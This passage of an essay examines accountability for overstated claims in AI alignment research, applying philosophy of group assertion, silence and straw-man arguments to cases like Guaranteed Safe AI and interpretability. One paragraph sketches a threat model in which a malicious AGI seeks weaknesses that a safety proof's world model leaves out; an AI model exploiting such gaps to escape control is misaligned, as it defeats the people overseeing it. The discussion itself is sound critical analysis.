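Those studies also used the journal article as a fixed baseline. A forum post often has no article behind it, and the same person may write the bold title and the careful qualifications at the same time. Where there is a paper, it may already overstate its results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) used papers from a 2023 conference to estimate the probability that a new method had beaten its rivals only by chance. That probability was above 5% for 86% of the papers on classifying images. The press-release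 studies would count a news story as accurate if it repeated such a paper's claim word for word.

Forums have one advantage over newspapers because critics and researchers can argue in front of the same readers, as Skalse and Murfet did. But somebody who reads only the title of a post, or hears about it at a party, won't see the correction.

A company blog is more like a press release, since journalists read it and the company can approve every word. But the company may also have done the research, published it on its own website and built a product on it, so there may be no independent article to compare the blog with. Putting caveats in the same paper, as Anthropic did, may not help much. In the press-release trial, only one story in five repeated a statement about cause and effect from the release, and a warning deep inside a long technical paper probably reaches even fewer people.

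## Who is accountable for the gap

When an enthusiast overstates a careful paper and the public believes the overstatement, people disagree about who is accountable. Some would blame only the enthusiast. Others would also blame everyone who supports the agenda, or the leaders who knew and kept quiet, or the researchers whose paper was easy to misread.

### Each person for their own words

Several commenters on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* would hold people responsible only for what they have said themselves. One suggests that a member confronted with the group's bold claim could reply that some people may argue for it, but this member hasn't and won't, because they disagree with it. The commenter thinks this reply works even if the group has an official platform, since people can belong to a group and reject part of its platform. The commenter makes an exception for members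 acting in an official capacity.

This rule gives a sensible result in the black-box case. Martin Casado answers for his statement to the Senate forum, and interpretability researchers who never said anything like it don't. The rule also covers less obvious cases. When Owen's reader answered Lin's objection by linking to Petra's paper, the reader was making a new claim, roughly that the paper supports Owen's promise. The reader is wrong about that, no matter who made the promise. Signing a letter counts too, so John Carmack answers for a sentence in the letter he signed, even though he hadn't proofread it.

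Judging people one at a time also avoids dismissing every cautious statement as part of the motte, which would leave no evidence that could clear the group. The forum post's writer still doesn't want to ban the accusation, since some groups do behave this way. A critic can keep the accusation open to disproof by saying in advance what would count against it, such as a leader contradicting an ally in public.

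But the rule excuses anyone who silently benefits from a false claim. It also ignores how members of a group affect each other's reputations. The same post quotes Scott Alexander, who wanted people to judge him on his own beliefs and not as a liberal, but found that he had no choice because whatever other liberals did affected what people thought of him. A funder who feels misled by one bold promise may likewise lose interest in the whole agenda, so its cautious members have a selfish reason to speak up even if they have no duty to.

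*Mob and Bailey*, by the LessWrong writer Screwtape, goes further and says that the pattern can arise when everyone is consistent and arguing in good faith, in which case nobody is to blame. Readers objected that people sometimes have to deal with a group as a group. Screwtape agreed for groups with a chain of command. Someone who wants the US military to change course can look for the officer who decides, which will work better than protesting outside the Pentagon, but deists have no such officer. Singular learning theory is more like deism in this respect, whereas Anthropic is like the military because somebody there can approve or correct a post.

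### Is an agenda a doctrine?

In a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics, Nicholas Shackel argued that critics can fairly hold a doctrine's declared adherents to all of it, even if each defends a different part. A doctrine is a body of propositions, and people who declare their adherence to it have accepted the whole body. Shackel's original target was a kind of doctrine, and he wanted to expose believers who advance the bold part while others protect them by defending the safe part. A critic who alleges a fallacy, however, needs a single invalid argument and can't build it out of remarks by several people. The simplest fallacy such a doctrine allows is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone offers the arguments for the modest claims as if they supported the bold ones.

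His argument depends on the declaration, because a person who recites a creed can't later disown its bolder lines by saying they only ever defended the mild ones. Working on a research agenda involves no such commitment. A doctoral student who measures λ in small networks has accepted Sumio Watanabe's theorems and presumably thinks the subject is worth a few years, but nobody asked the student to affirm that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

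Guaranteed Safe AI comes closest to having a shared statement of belief. Seventeen people signed a paper that names, defines and argues for the agenda, and a critic can reasonably ask any of them to defend its claim that the approach is necessary. But the same paper says there may be other routes, so a signature doesn't show which of the two statements the signatory believes. The subtitle about "the only path to controllable AGI" comes from an earlier paper, which only two of the seventeen wrote.

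A critic can then ask a supporter whether they accept a particular bold claim. A supporter who accepts it is a bold speaker and can defend it, while one who doesn't never held that part of the supposed doctrine. Either way, the critic is judging the person's own words. Shackel's argument still applies to people who recruit or raise money under a label but won't say which claims it covers.

### Who can speak for an agenda

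In *Group Assertion*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2017) describes two ways a group can make a statement. Its members can make it together, like stranded tourists who spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. More often, a spokesperson with the authority to speak on the subject makes it for them. Lackey imagines a tobacco company that hires someone to tell the public that smoking is safe. A reporter asks whether smoking causes a particular disease, and the spokesperson says no. The company has now denied the link, even though nobody there has heard of the disease.

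She also distinguishes bad spokespersons from rogue ones. A bad spokesperson has the authority to speak for the group but uses it incompetently, so the statement still belongs to the group, which has to retract it. A rogue speaks on a subject outside their authority, or isn't acting for the group at all. That statement is the rogue's own, and the group can disown it.

On this account, most enthusiasts don't speak for an agenda, because nobody has given them the authority. Owen's newsletter expresses his own opinions about value anchoring, even when he writes "we". Amodei does have the authority to speak for Anthropic, so he committed the company when he announced its goal for 2027. His bet on a reliable scan reads more like a personal forecast.

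Lackey accepts that someone can acquire the authority to speak for a group because nobody objects. For example, Mary, a protester outside a dean's office, tells reporters what the protesters believe. On the first day she is giving only her own account of their views, but if they keep meeting and never object to her interviews, she eventually becomes their spokesperson. An enthusiast who regularly explains an agenda to journalists, with the researchers' knowledge, could drift into the same position. But the protesters can hear Mary and so could object. Lackey doubts that silence confers authority when people are unable to object, and the same doubt should apply when researchers have never seen an enthusiast's newsletter.

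Accountability is harder to assign when a paper has many authors. Lackey counts a sentence as the team's statement if the team composed it together, but if each member wrote a separate part, the paper is only a collection of individual statements. Readers of the seventeen-author paper can't tell which kind they are reading. A signatory can regard an awkward sentence as a colleague's, even though it carries the authority of all seventeen names, including Yoshua Bengio's and Stuart Russell's. Authors could avoid this by noting which of them endorse the boldest claims, much as judges write separate opinions.

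Open letters raise a similar problem. Lackey remarks that a client with a sloppy lawyer may end up accepting a settlement the client never wanted. Carmack was in roughly that position when he let the drafters of the letter to President Biden speak for him about open-source AI. They did it badly, but it was still up to him to retract the sentence they wrote.

Other philosophers dispute the theory. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account can't separate what a group states from what it implies. That distinction matters for Guaranteed Safe AI because its seventeen authors implied approval of the 2023 provable safety paper by recommending it, but did not repeat its claim that provable safety is the only path. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into two kinds of group statement.

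### What leaders owe once they know

A leader who doesn't speak for the enthusiasts may still have to object to their overstatements. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, argues that people have a duty to object to claims they know to be false or unwarranted. An objection, in her sense, is a statement meant to correct the record, whether or not it persuades anyone. The duty is partly moral, since false claims can hurt people, but she thinks it would exist even if nothing practical depended on the claim. A social scientist could fairly be angry at a colleague who knew her data were wrong and said nothing, even if the error did no harm.

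Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity. People must give something, but they have some choice about when and to whom, and the rich owe more than the poor. Similarly, people with more expertise and less to lose have a greater duty to object. The head of a research team can contradict an ally more safely than a student who needs a reference, and more people will listen.

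Lackey thinks the duty belongs to groups, so it also depends on what others do. If three people hear a colleague wrongly say that the dean is resigning, only one of them needs to correct the mistake. If the others stay silent, more of the duty falls on whoever is left. She imagines two people walking past a pond where two children are drowning. One rescues a child while the other stands and watches. Having done a fair share doesn't entitle the rescuer to let the second child drown.

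In the black-box case, Nanda and Leo Gao said publicly that the field didn't understand neural networks, which relieved their colleagues of some of the burden. It didn't relieve Andreessen Horowitz, which had sent its claim to two governments that may never have seen the researchers' replies. Lackey's account also implies that Yann LeCun, who had more expertise than Carmack, had more reason to check the sentence before signing.

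Sometimes an expert has no choice but to correct a claim. A cancer researcher needn't correct every mistake about cancer, but if a colleague at a conference speaks hopefully of a treatment that the researcher has found harmful, the researcher has to say that it's harmful. Similarly, an interpretability expert needn't answer every stranger who repeats the black-box claim online, but would have to correct it when advising a senator who is about to rely on it.

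Nobody could correct every overstatement. Suppose an agenda has 200 enthusiasts who each overstate it once a month, and a good correction takes 20 minutes. Correcting them all would take a leader almost 67 hours a month. The corrections would also stop working, because people stop listening to anyone who objects to everything. Lackey argues that 35 objections from one person carry less weight than the same 35 from different people.

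Leaders who correct only a few bold posts could seem to approve of the others. In another of her examples, two witnesses know that neither of two murder suspects is guilty. One witness clears the first suspect and says nothing about the second, so the police reasonably conclude that the second did it. A single public statement of what the agenda does and doesn't claim avoids both problems, because other people can link to it.

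### What silence shows

Critics often treat a leader's silence as agreement. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has defended a version of this inference, which Klieber (2024) disputes in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*. In Klieber's example, Charly tells Burcu that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing. According to Goldberg, Charly may assume that Burcu doesn't reject the claim, because conversation is cooperative and silent disagreement is uncooperative. In a serious exchange of information, Charly may even assume that Burcu believes it.

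Goldberg allows many exceptions. The assumption fails if the exchange isn't really a conversation, as when a stranger on a train won't stop talking. It also fails if the listener has a better reason to keep quiet, perhaps because objecting would be dangerous, rude or not worth the effort.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks these exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People save their objections for when they matter. Some lack the power to object safely, and some are shy or come from cultures where silence can mean either agreement or dissent. Many are tired or distracted, which others usually can't see. Klieber also wants to judge silence case by case, and describes cases where it conveys disagreement even though none of Goldberg's exceptions apply.

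The disagreement matters less for alignment agendas, because even Goldberg's principle covers only people who are visibly silent in a conversation, which excludes a researcher who has never opened Owen's newsletter. Silence means more from a researcher who answers every other comment in a thread but skips the one that misuses their paper. It probably means most from a co-author who has read the draft. Even then, outsiders may not know what was said in private. Jesse Hoogland thanked Daniel Murfet for feedback on his post about singular learning theory, but readers can't tell whether Murfet had objected to the title.

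Asking is more reliable than guessing, which is why a commenter called Viliam proposed a public-denial test under *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*. An example with invented numbers shows why asking helps. Suppose a critic thinks a cautious researcher is equally likely to be honest or to be knowingly providing cover. Suppose also that 40% of honest researchers would at some point correct a bold ally in public unprompted, compared with 5% of those providing cover.

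| What the critic sees | Chance that the researcher is providing cover |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| An unprompted public correction | 11% |
| No correction | 61% |
| A refusal when asked directly | 82% |

The last row assumes that, when asked, 80% of the honest researchers would agree to deny the claim and 10% of the others would. On these figures, silence is weak evidence, while a correction or a refusal is fairly strong. The figures would change if honest researchers often refused, and some would. Another commenter pointed out that giving in to every stranger who threatens one's reputation would take a great deal of time.

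Most of the leaders in the five cases pass this test, because they denied the bold claims in public. Nora Ammann passes too, although she had signed a paper recommending another that calls provable safety the only path.

Another commenter on the same post doesn't expect reasonable people to volunteer denials, only to admit, when challenged, that some allies are saying crazy things, and not to gloss over it out of solidarity. But if the reasonable person gains a lot from the unreasonable one and won't condemn them, the commenter suspects a "good cop, bad cop" routine. The suspicion is fair if both conditions hold. Benefit alone shows only a possible motive, because almost everyone in a field gains something from its popularity. The bold posts about singular learning theory probably brought Murfet's work new readers, and he corrected the posts anyway.

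### Authors who could see it coming

An author can often prevent a misreading by adding a few words before publication, whereas a correction comes after the damage is done. This is why Stephen Casper suggested that interpretability researchers write defensively.

*mottes and baileys in ai discourse* applies the same thought to campaigns about AI risk. Its writer was responding partly to Dean Ball's worries about a public statement against building superintelligence. Many people can agree with such a simple statement, but some will then use it to argue for policies other supporters never had in mind. The writer thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, chooses its words carefully at its best. But people get rushed or angry, and careless people will take up the same ideas.

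The post mainly advises people who propose a simple statement to "be clear on what the bailey is". The writer credits MIRI with usually doing this, since it says openly that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, even though many readers will dislike that policy. The writer also asks critics to give some slack, but not an infinite amount, to people who try to prevent misuse.

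For a research agenda, this would mean putting the ambitious claim next to the modest one and saying which of them the evidence supports. Liam Carroll defended his bold title by saying that a new theory also has to get noticed. The studies of press releases and abstracts don't settle whether bold wording helps with that. Even if a bold title does attract readers, a plain sentence underneath it would drive few of them away.

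Authors are accountable for mistakes that a hurried but honest reader would make. The most likely ones come from the title, or from a technical word with a different everyday meaning. It would be unfair to blame authors for someone like Casado, who kept displaying his claim after admitting it was untrue.

Hoogland and Carroll might not have foreseen in early 2023 how people would take their titles, but they knew after the argument with Joar Skalse that November. Adding a note to a forum post takes a few minutes, yet neither post had one almost three years later, which is harder to excuse than the original titles.

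### Control, knowledge, benefit and cost

Whoever makes a bold statement is accountable for it. How accountable anyone else is depends mainly on whether they could control the speaker, what they knew, what they gained, and how much of a burden correcting the statement would be for them.

Accountability depends first on knowledge, since nobody can correct a claim they have never heard. But people who profit from a claim, such as a laboratory that raises money on it, ought to look harder at what was promised. What a person has to do also depends on their control over the claim. An ordinary colleague can only disagree in public, whereas an employer or co-author can get the sentence changed or refuse to put their name to it. Serious personal consequences excuse a good deal of silence. Paul Christiano, for example, would have had to criticise his employer. This excuse weakens as the stakes rise,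 and it is weakest when a government is about to act on the claim.

Applied to some of the people in the five cases, this gives roughly the following:

| Who | Control over the bold wording | Knew about the gap? | Gained from it | Cost of correcting it | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and Carroll | Full | Yes, by November 2023 | Readers for the theory | A few minutes | A note on each post, still missing in August 2026 |
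| Murfet | Some, through feedback on one post | Yes | Attention for his field | Criticising his own side | A public correction, which he made |
| Casado and his firm | Full | Yes, at least once critics pressed him | An argument against regulation | A letter and some embarrassment | A correction to both governments, which they apparently never sent |
| Nanda, on the black-box claim | None | Yes | Nothing obvious | Little | A share of the experts' duty to object, which he met |
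| Ammann, on "the only path" | None over the 2023 paper, some over the 2024 one that recommends it | Yes | Some credit from a shared agenda | Disagreeing with co-authors | A public statement of her own view, which she gave |

In the invented example, Petra isn't accountable for Owen's newsletter as long as she hasn't heard of it. Once she sees his reader use her paper against Lin, it would be enough to reply with two sentences about what the paper found, which Lin could link to the next time it happened. If Owen's promise starts to bring her laboratory donations, she should tell the donors herself what the paper found, because they probably haven't read her reply.

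## Which statement a critic should answer

Even if everyone is responsible for their own words, a critic still has to decide whose words to criticise. Lin could answer Owen's promise that value anchoring will keep AI on humanity's side, or Petra's result on three small models. If she answers Owen, somebody will object that no serious researcher makes that promise, but she may have nothing to criticise in Petra's result, because it is true.

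### Why answer the cautious statement

Leaders usually defend the cautious statement when technical critics question them, so a critic who wants to know whether the work is any good should take that statement seriously. Refuting a worse version doesn't refute the cautious one. Lin might show that Owen's promise is unfounded, but that wouldn't disprove Petra's result, and it might not weaken the case for funding her next experiment.

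A critic who chooses too easy an opponent is attacking a weak man. Textbooks usually describe a straw man as a distortion of what somebody said, but *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified another kind. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises the idea: a critic can also misrepresent the state of a whole debate by selecting a relatively weak opponent. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) adds the hollow man, a position that the critic invents and attributes to nobody in particular, often with the words "some say". An attack on people who think "alignment is solved" would be a hollow man if it quoted none of them.

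The conference paper *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes the weak man argument, in which a critic refutes the weakest of an opponent's real arguments and then draws a wider conclusion about the opponent or the rest of the case. In one example, Serenity gives several reasons for eating local food, including less use of petroleum-based fertiliser, less transport and support for local farms. Archer replies that shorter journeys save hardly any fuel and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered the other reasons.

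A weak-man argument can mislead readers even if every quotation is accurate, because readers tend to assume that a critic who answers only one argument has picked the best one.

The damage may also last. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), Scott Alexander describes an "inoculation effect" in which people who see someone demolish a terrible argument for an idea are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they meet a much better argument for it. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much this matters for alignment research. But a reader who has enjoyed an attack on "the only path to controllable AGI" could easily be less patient with a modest proposal to verify a power grid's controller.

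Alexander's essay also explains why careful people defend careless ones. In his example, Alice says she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. Beth, who diagnosed herself after a lot of research, could agree, but she objects because she expects careful and careless self-diagnosers to be judged alike. Petra would be in a similar position if Lin ridiculed Owen in a way that made all anchoring research look silly. If Petra then defended the field, Lin would see a careful researcher defending a reckless one, and might conclude that the field had been using a motte-and-bailey all along. A critic who targets the weakest speaker can therefore help create the pattern she is criticizing.

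### Why answer the bold statement

A critic should answer the bold statement when people are about to act on it. When Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that the black box problem was solved, Neel Nanda and Leo Gao wouldn't have helped anyone by refuting a more sophisticated version of the claim, because the governments hadn't received it. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* similarly argues that when a distorted accusation is all over the media and people are using it to attack others, critics should spend most of their effort on it, even if there is a reasonable objection behind it.

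Alexander accepts this too. If members of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American group that pickets funerals, throw bricks through an atheist's window, the atheist has a right to complain about them. But the complaint will hurt other religious people, who have a right not to have their views discredited by it. Alexander calls these problems equal and opposite and doesn't offer a rule for choosing between them.

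*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that ambiguous terms in AI research drive cycles of hype, hide limitations and shape policy. It calls ambiguity "strategic" if somebody exploits it for gain, either deliberately or in a way they could have foreseen. On this view, a critic can object to the effect of a word like "guaranteed" without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The definition may be too broad, though, because almost any technical term that also has an everyday meaning will foreseeably confuse some people and benefit others.

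If the bold statement implies the cautious one, refuting the cautious one refutes both. But leaders defend the cautious statement because it is hard to refute, and if it turns out to be true, a critic who answered only that statement still doesn't know whether the bold one is true.

Joar Skalse avoided this problem by accepting the theorems of singular learning theory and criticising what people concluded from them. If he had only tried to refute what the theory's leading researchers would defend, he could not have written his post.

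A critic still has to show that the bold statement matters. *Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves* (2021) is a blog post by someone accused of a motte-and-bailey for refusing to defend a view they thought their opponents had made up. It asks how often one person's bailey is another person's straw man. Somebody in every field has said something foolish, so one example doesn't show that a view is common or influential. The post contrasts an obscure assistant professor's silly remark with censorship laws that several states have passed. By that standard, the black-box claim deserved an answer even though few people had written it, while a stray forum comment usually doesn't.

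Answering a weak argument can be fair. In another example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Angelina mocks a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She doesn't suggest that this is the best her opponents can do, so she commits no fallacy. Clearing away weak arguments that have many followers can even be useful, according to the paper. A critic commits the fallacy by using the weak argument to end the discussion early or to make the other side look unworthy of a hearing.

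This removes much of the conflict between the two targets. Lin can answer Owen as sharply as she likes, as long as she concludes only that Owen's promise is unsupported. It would be unfair to conclude that anchoring research is worthless.

### When the critic improves the argument

A critic who tries to be fair by steelmanning, or answering the strongest version of an opponent's argument that the critic can build, can end up refuting a position that nobody holds. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger argues that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but a poor habit for most arguments, because it makes people's real beliefs and mistakes harder to see. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who finds it unsatisfying to discuss steelmanned versions of his arguments because they rarely resemble his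 views. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a steelman is usually weaker than the original.

Bensinger would rather have critics try to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", a term from the economist Bryan Caplan. To pass, a critic has to state the opponent's view as clearly and persuasively as the opponent could. Bensinger wants the critic to get the beliefs and reasons right, and doesn't care whether they imitate the opponent's vocabulary.

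Zack M. Davis replied in January 2024 with *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He usually wants to know what is true, not what somebody else believes. If he can repair a faulty criticism of his ideas, the repaired version may reveal a mistake that he would have missed by rebutting the original. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. He couldn't pass the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he needs to. But he grants that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse, and he would ask them to take the test first.

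A commenter under Davis's post suggests that steelmanning works best for positions, not people, which seems to settle most of the dispute. A funder deciding whether to pay for verified grid controllers wants the best case for them, even if no advocate has made it. Someone who accuses Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of promising too much has to criticise what they promised. A critic can assess the best case and the actual promises in one article, but should say which arguments came from the advocates and which are the critic's own.

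Improving an argument can also be unfair to people who criticised the original. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call an inappropriate improvement an "iron man". *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives an example from a 2012 American television interview, in which the politician Eric Cantor denied that President Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's time in office. This claim was better than Cantor's but different, and it made Stahl look as if she had her facts wrong. The paper treats making earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man as one sign that an improvement has become a fallacy.

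Something similar could happen to Andrew Dickson, who criticised promises of perfect safety. Readers who assume that every advocate always meant Nora Ammann's milder idea of a guarantee will think Dickson invented his target, although the 2023 paper came close to making such a promise. In *Against steelmanning*, Smith warns that steelmanning can become "sanewashing", which means making an extreme position sound more reasonable than it is.

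### Answer one person, or replace the word

Screwtape, who wrote the dialogue about the Tautology Club, advises a critic facing a crowd to pick one person, ask what that person believes, and discuss only that before moving on to someone else. This helps because people can support the same thing for different reasons. In Screwtape's housing policy example, one opponent of zoning boards objects that they infringe people's rights and another that they raise prices. A single reply is unlikely to persuade both, and the same goes for a researcher who values interpretability as basic science and a regulator who wants to use it for safety checks.

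Answering one person can still persuade many. Screwtape gives the example of someone who thinks whales are fish because they live in the sea. A good reply may persuade everyone who holds this belief for the same reason, though not people who hold it for a different one.

The advice works less well when many statements together cause the trouble. *Weak Men Are Superweapons* asks the reader to imagine being a Jew in czarist Russia. One day everyone is discussing a murder by a Jewish man. Another day the priest preaches about the death of Christ, and later people complain about Jewish bankers. Nobody mentions the reader, and each remark on its own seems hard to object to. But when the reader has a business dispute with a Christian neighbour, the whole town is ready to take the neighbour's side.

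The stakes are much lower for an alignment agenda, but a false impression can build up in the same way. A donor might read a bold title, hear a hopeful podcast, see famous names on a paper and conclude that a problem is nearly solved. If a critic questioned each author separately, they might all give reasonable answers, and the donor would still be wrong. The critic can object to the overall effect by describing the false belief, showing that people hold it and finding someone in a position to correct it. Daniel Murfet gave some evidence of such a belief when he reported meeting people who thought singular learning theory had explained why networks generalise. But the critic can't claim that any one author stated the donor's belief.

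Alexander's remedy is to replace a disputed word with what it stands for. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* he refuses even to ask which version of feminism is the "real" one, because people should argue about a definite claim and not about whether to feel good or bad about a label. Nobody has to decide what the "real" Guaranteed Safe AI is, either. The vague question "Does Guaranteed Safe AI work?" could become two questions:

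- Can a verifier show that a grid controller's plans have less than a 1% chance of overloading a line in the next hour, without rejecting most of the good plans?
- Is formal proof the only way for people to control an AI that is more intelligent than they are?

Someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other. For example, provable safety might be the only way to get controllable AGI and still be unachievable.

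*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* objects that this remedy fails in a crowd. That is probably true of a live thread, where a dozen people may each replace the word with something different. It is less of a problem in an article, because the critic can write out each claim and name the people who made it. The critic still has to decide which claim is worth answering.

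### A procedure for critics

The useful parts of this advice fit together into five steps:

1. Quote the bold statement and the cautious one, and give the date of each. Dates can rule out a supposed influence, as they did for Anthropic's 2024 sentence about interpretable features, which came after the letter to President Biden.
2. Name the people who made each statement, and check whether they still hold it.
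3. Say which decision depends on which statement. A decision might be about money, a law or somebody's career.
4. Criticise the statements separately and draw a separate conclusion about each.
5. Ask the agenda's leaders which statements they endorse, preferably before publishing, and report what they say.

In the last step, asking a plain question is better than accusing anyone of a motte-and-bailey. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* often catches themselves switching between two versions of an idea, and says the switch is very hard to feel. The commenter expects an accusation to make people defensive rather than prompt them to check whether they have switched.

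### The procedure applied to Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro made the bold statement in 2023 with the phrase "the only path to controllable AGI", and Omohundro still held something close to it when he commented on Ammann's reply. Ammann's 2025 summary, "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", is the cautious statement. The 2024 paper that all three signed contains both bold and cautious claims, so a critic should quote particular sentences from it rather than treat the whole paper as one or the other.

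The next step is to match the statements to decisions:

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Should a government ban any AGI that lacks a proof of safety? | Mostly the bold statement |
| Should funders drop other kinds of safety research? | The bold statement, and evidence that the path is usable |
| Should a grid operator try out a verified controller? | The cautious statement |
| Should ARIA, the UK funder, pay for tools that verify software? | Neither, as long as the tools make software more secure |

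The last row matters because ARIA has moved its main focus to cybersecurity. A critic could refute both statements and still have no argument against most of the programme's current work.

Lin might write this about the bold statement:

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI". They expect a malicious AGI to find and exploit any weakness that a proof hasn't ruled out. But a proof about a physical system rules out only the weaknesses that its world model covers. By their reasoning, the AGI would look for a weakness that the model leaves out, and people would need observation and testing to find it first. Provable safety therefore relies on methods that they don't trust to control AGI. They may be right that everything else will fail, but in that case nobody has a reliable path yet. A government shouldn't assume that an AGI is under control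 because its developer has supplied a proof. This isn't an argument against verifying simpler systems, such as a power grid controller.

Her paragraph about the cautious statement would need different evidence, because it leads to a different decision:

Ammann argued in 2025 that verification suits well-understood systems such as power grids. She is right that a proof can limit a risk without removing it, and that a model can be useful without predicting everything exactly. But nobody knows how many safe plans the verifier would reject. It has to allow for every level of demand and every fault that the model permits. If those ranges are wide, it might reject most safe plans, leaving the backup controller to run the grid. Ammann expects AI to make proofs easier to produce, but a proof doesn't help if the limit it proves is too loose to use. A team could test a verifier on a year of past grid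 data and publish the share of safe plans it rejected. A funder should pay for that test before paying for a full-scale system.

Lin's first paragraph would hold even if verified controllers worked perfectly, and her second doesn't depend on Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. She also improved the second by granting Ammann's two best points at the start. This kind of steelmanning is helpful because Ammann did make those points.

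If an advocate connects the two statements, Lin has to answer the connection too. The advocate might cite a successful grid controller as proof that the 2023 paper was right. Lin could reply that the controller shows only that one method works on one kind of system, not that other methods fail or that this one would work on a superintelligent AI.

Finally, Lin should ask the people involved. Tegmark and Omohundro could say whether they still believe there is only one path. The 2024 paper's fourteen other authors could say whether they think the approach is necessary. Ammann has already given her view publicly, and Lin can quote it. A "no comment" wouldn't prove much, but a clear answer would save Lin's readers from guessing.

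### When one answer is enough

Critics don't always need to answer both statements. If no identifiable person has made the bold one, as seems to be the case for "alignment is solved", they can ignore it and discuss what people did say. They can also skip a statement that doesn't affect the decision at hand. Someone reviewing a grant to measure λ in small networks needn't discuss whether singular learning theory explains generalisation, unless the applicant uses that claim to justify the money. If a senator has just read the black-box claim, an adviser should explain that it is false and can leave the details of sparse autoencoders for later.

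A withdrawn statement usually needs no further answer if the people who relied on it know it was withdrawn. Martin Casado admitted under pressure that his claim was untrue, but the admission was of little use to a Senate forum that still had the original claim in its records.

Sometimes one objection applies to both statements. For example, a proof about a power grid or a superintelligence is only as good as its world model. This objection may be much stronger for superintelligence, because engineers can compare a grid model with years of measurements, while nobody has measurements of a superintelligence. A critic who uses it against both statements should say how much it weakens each.
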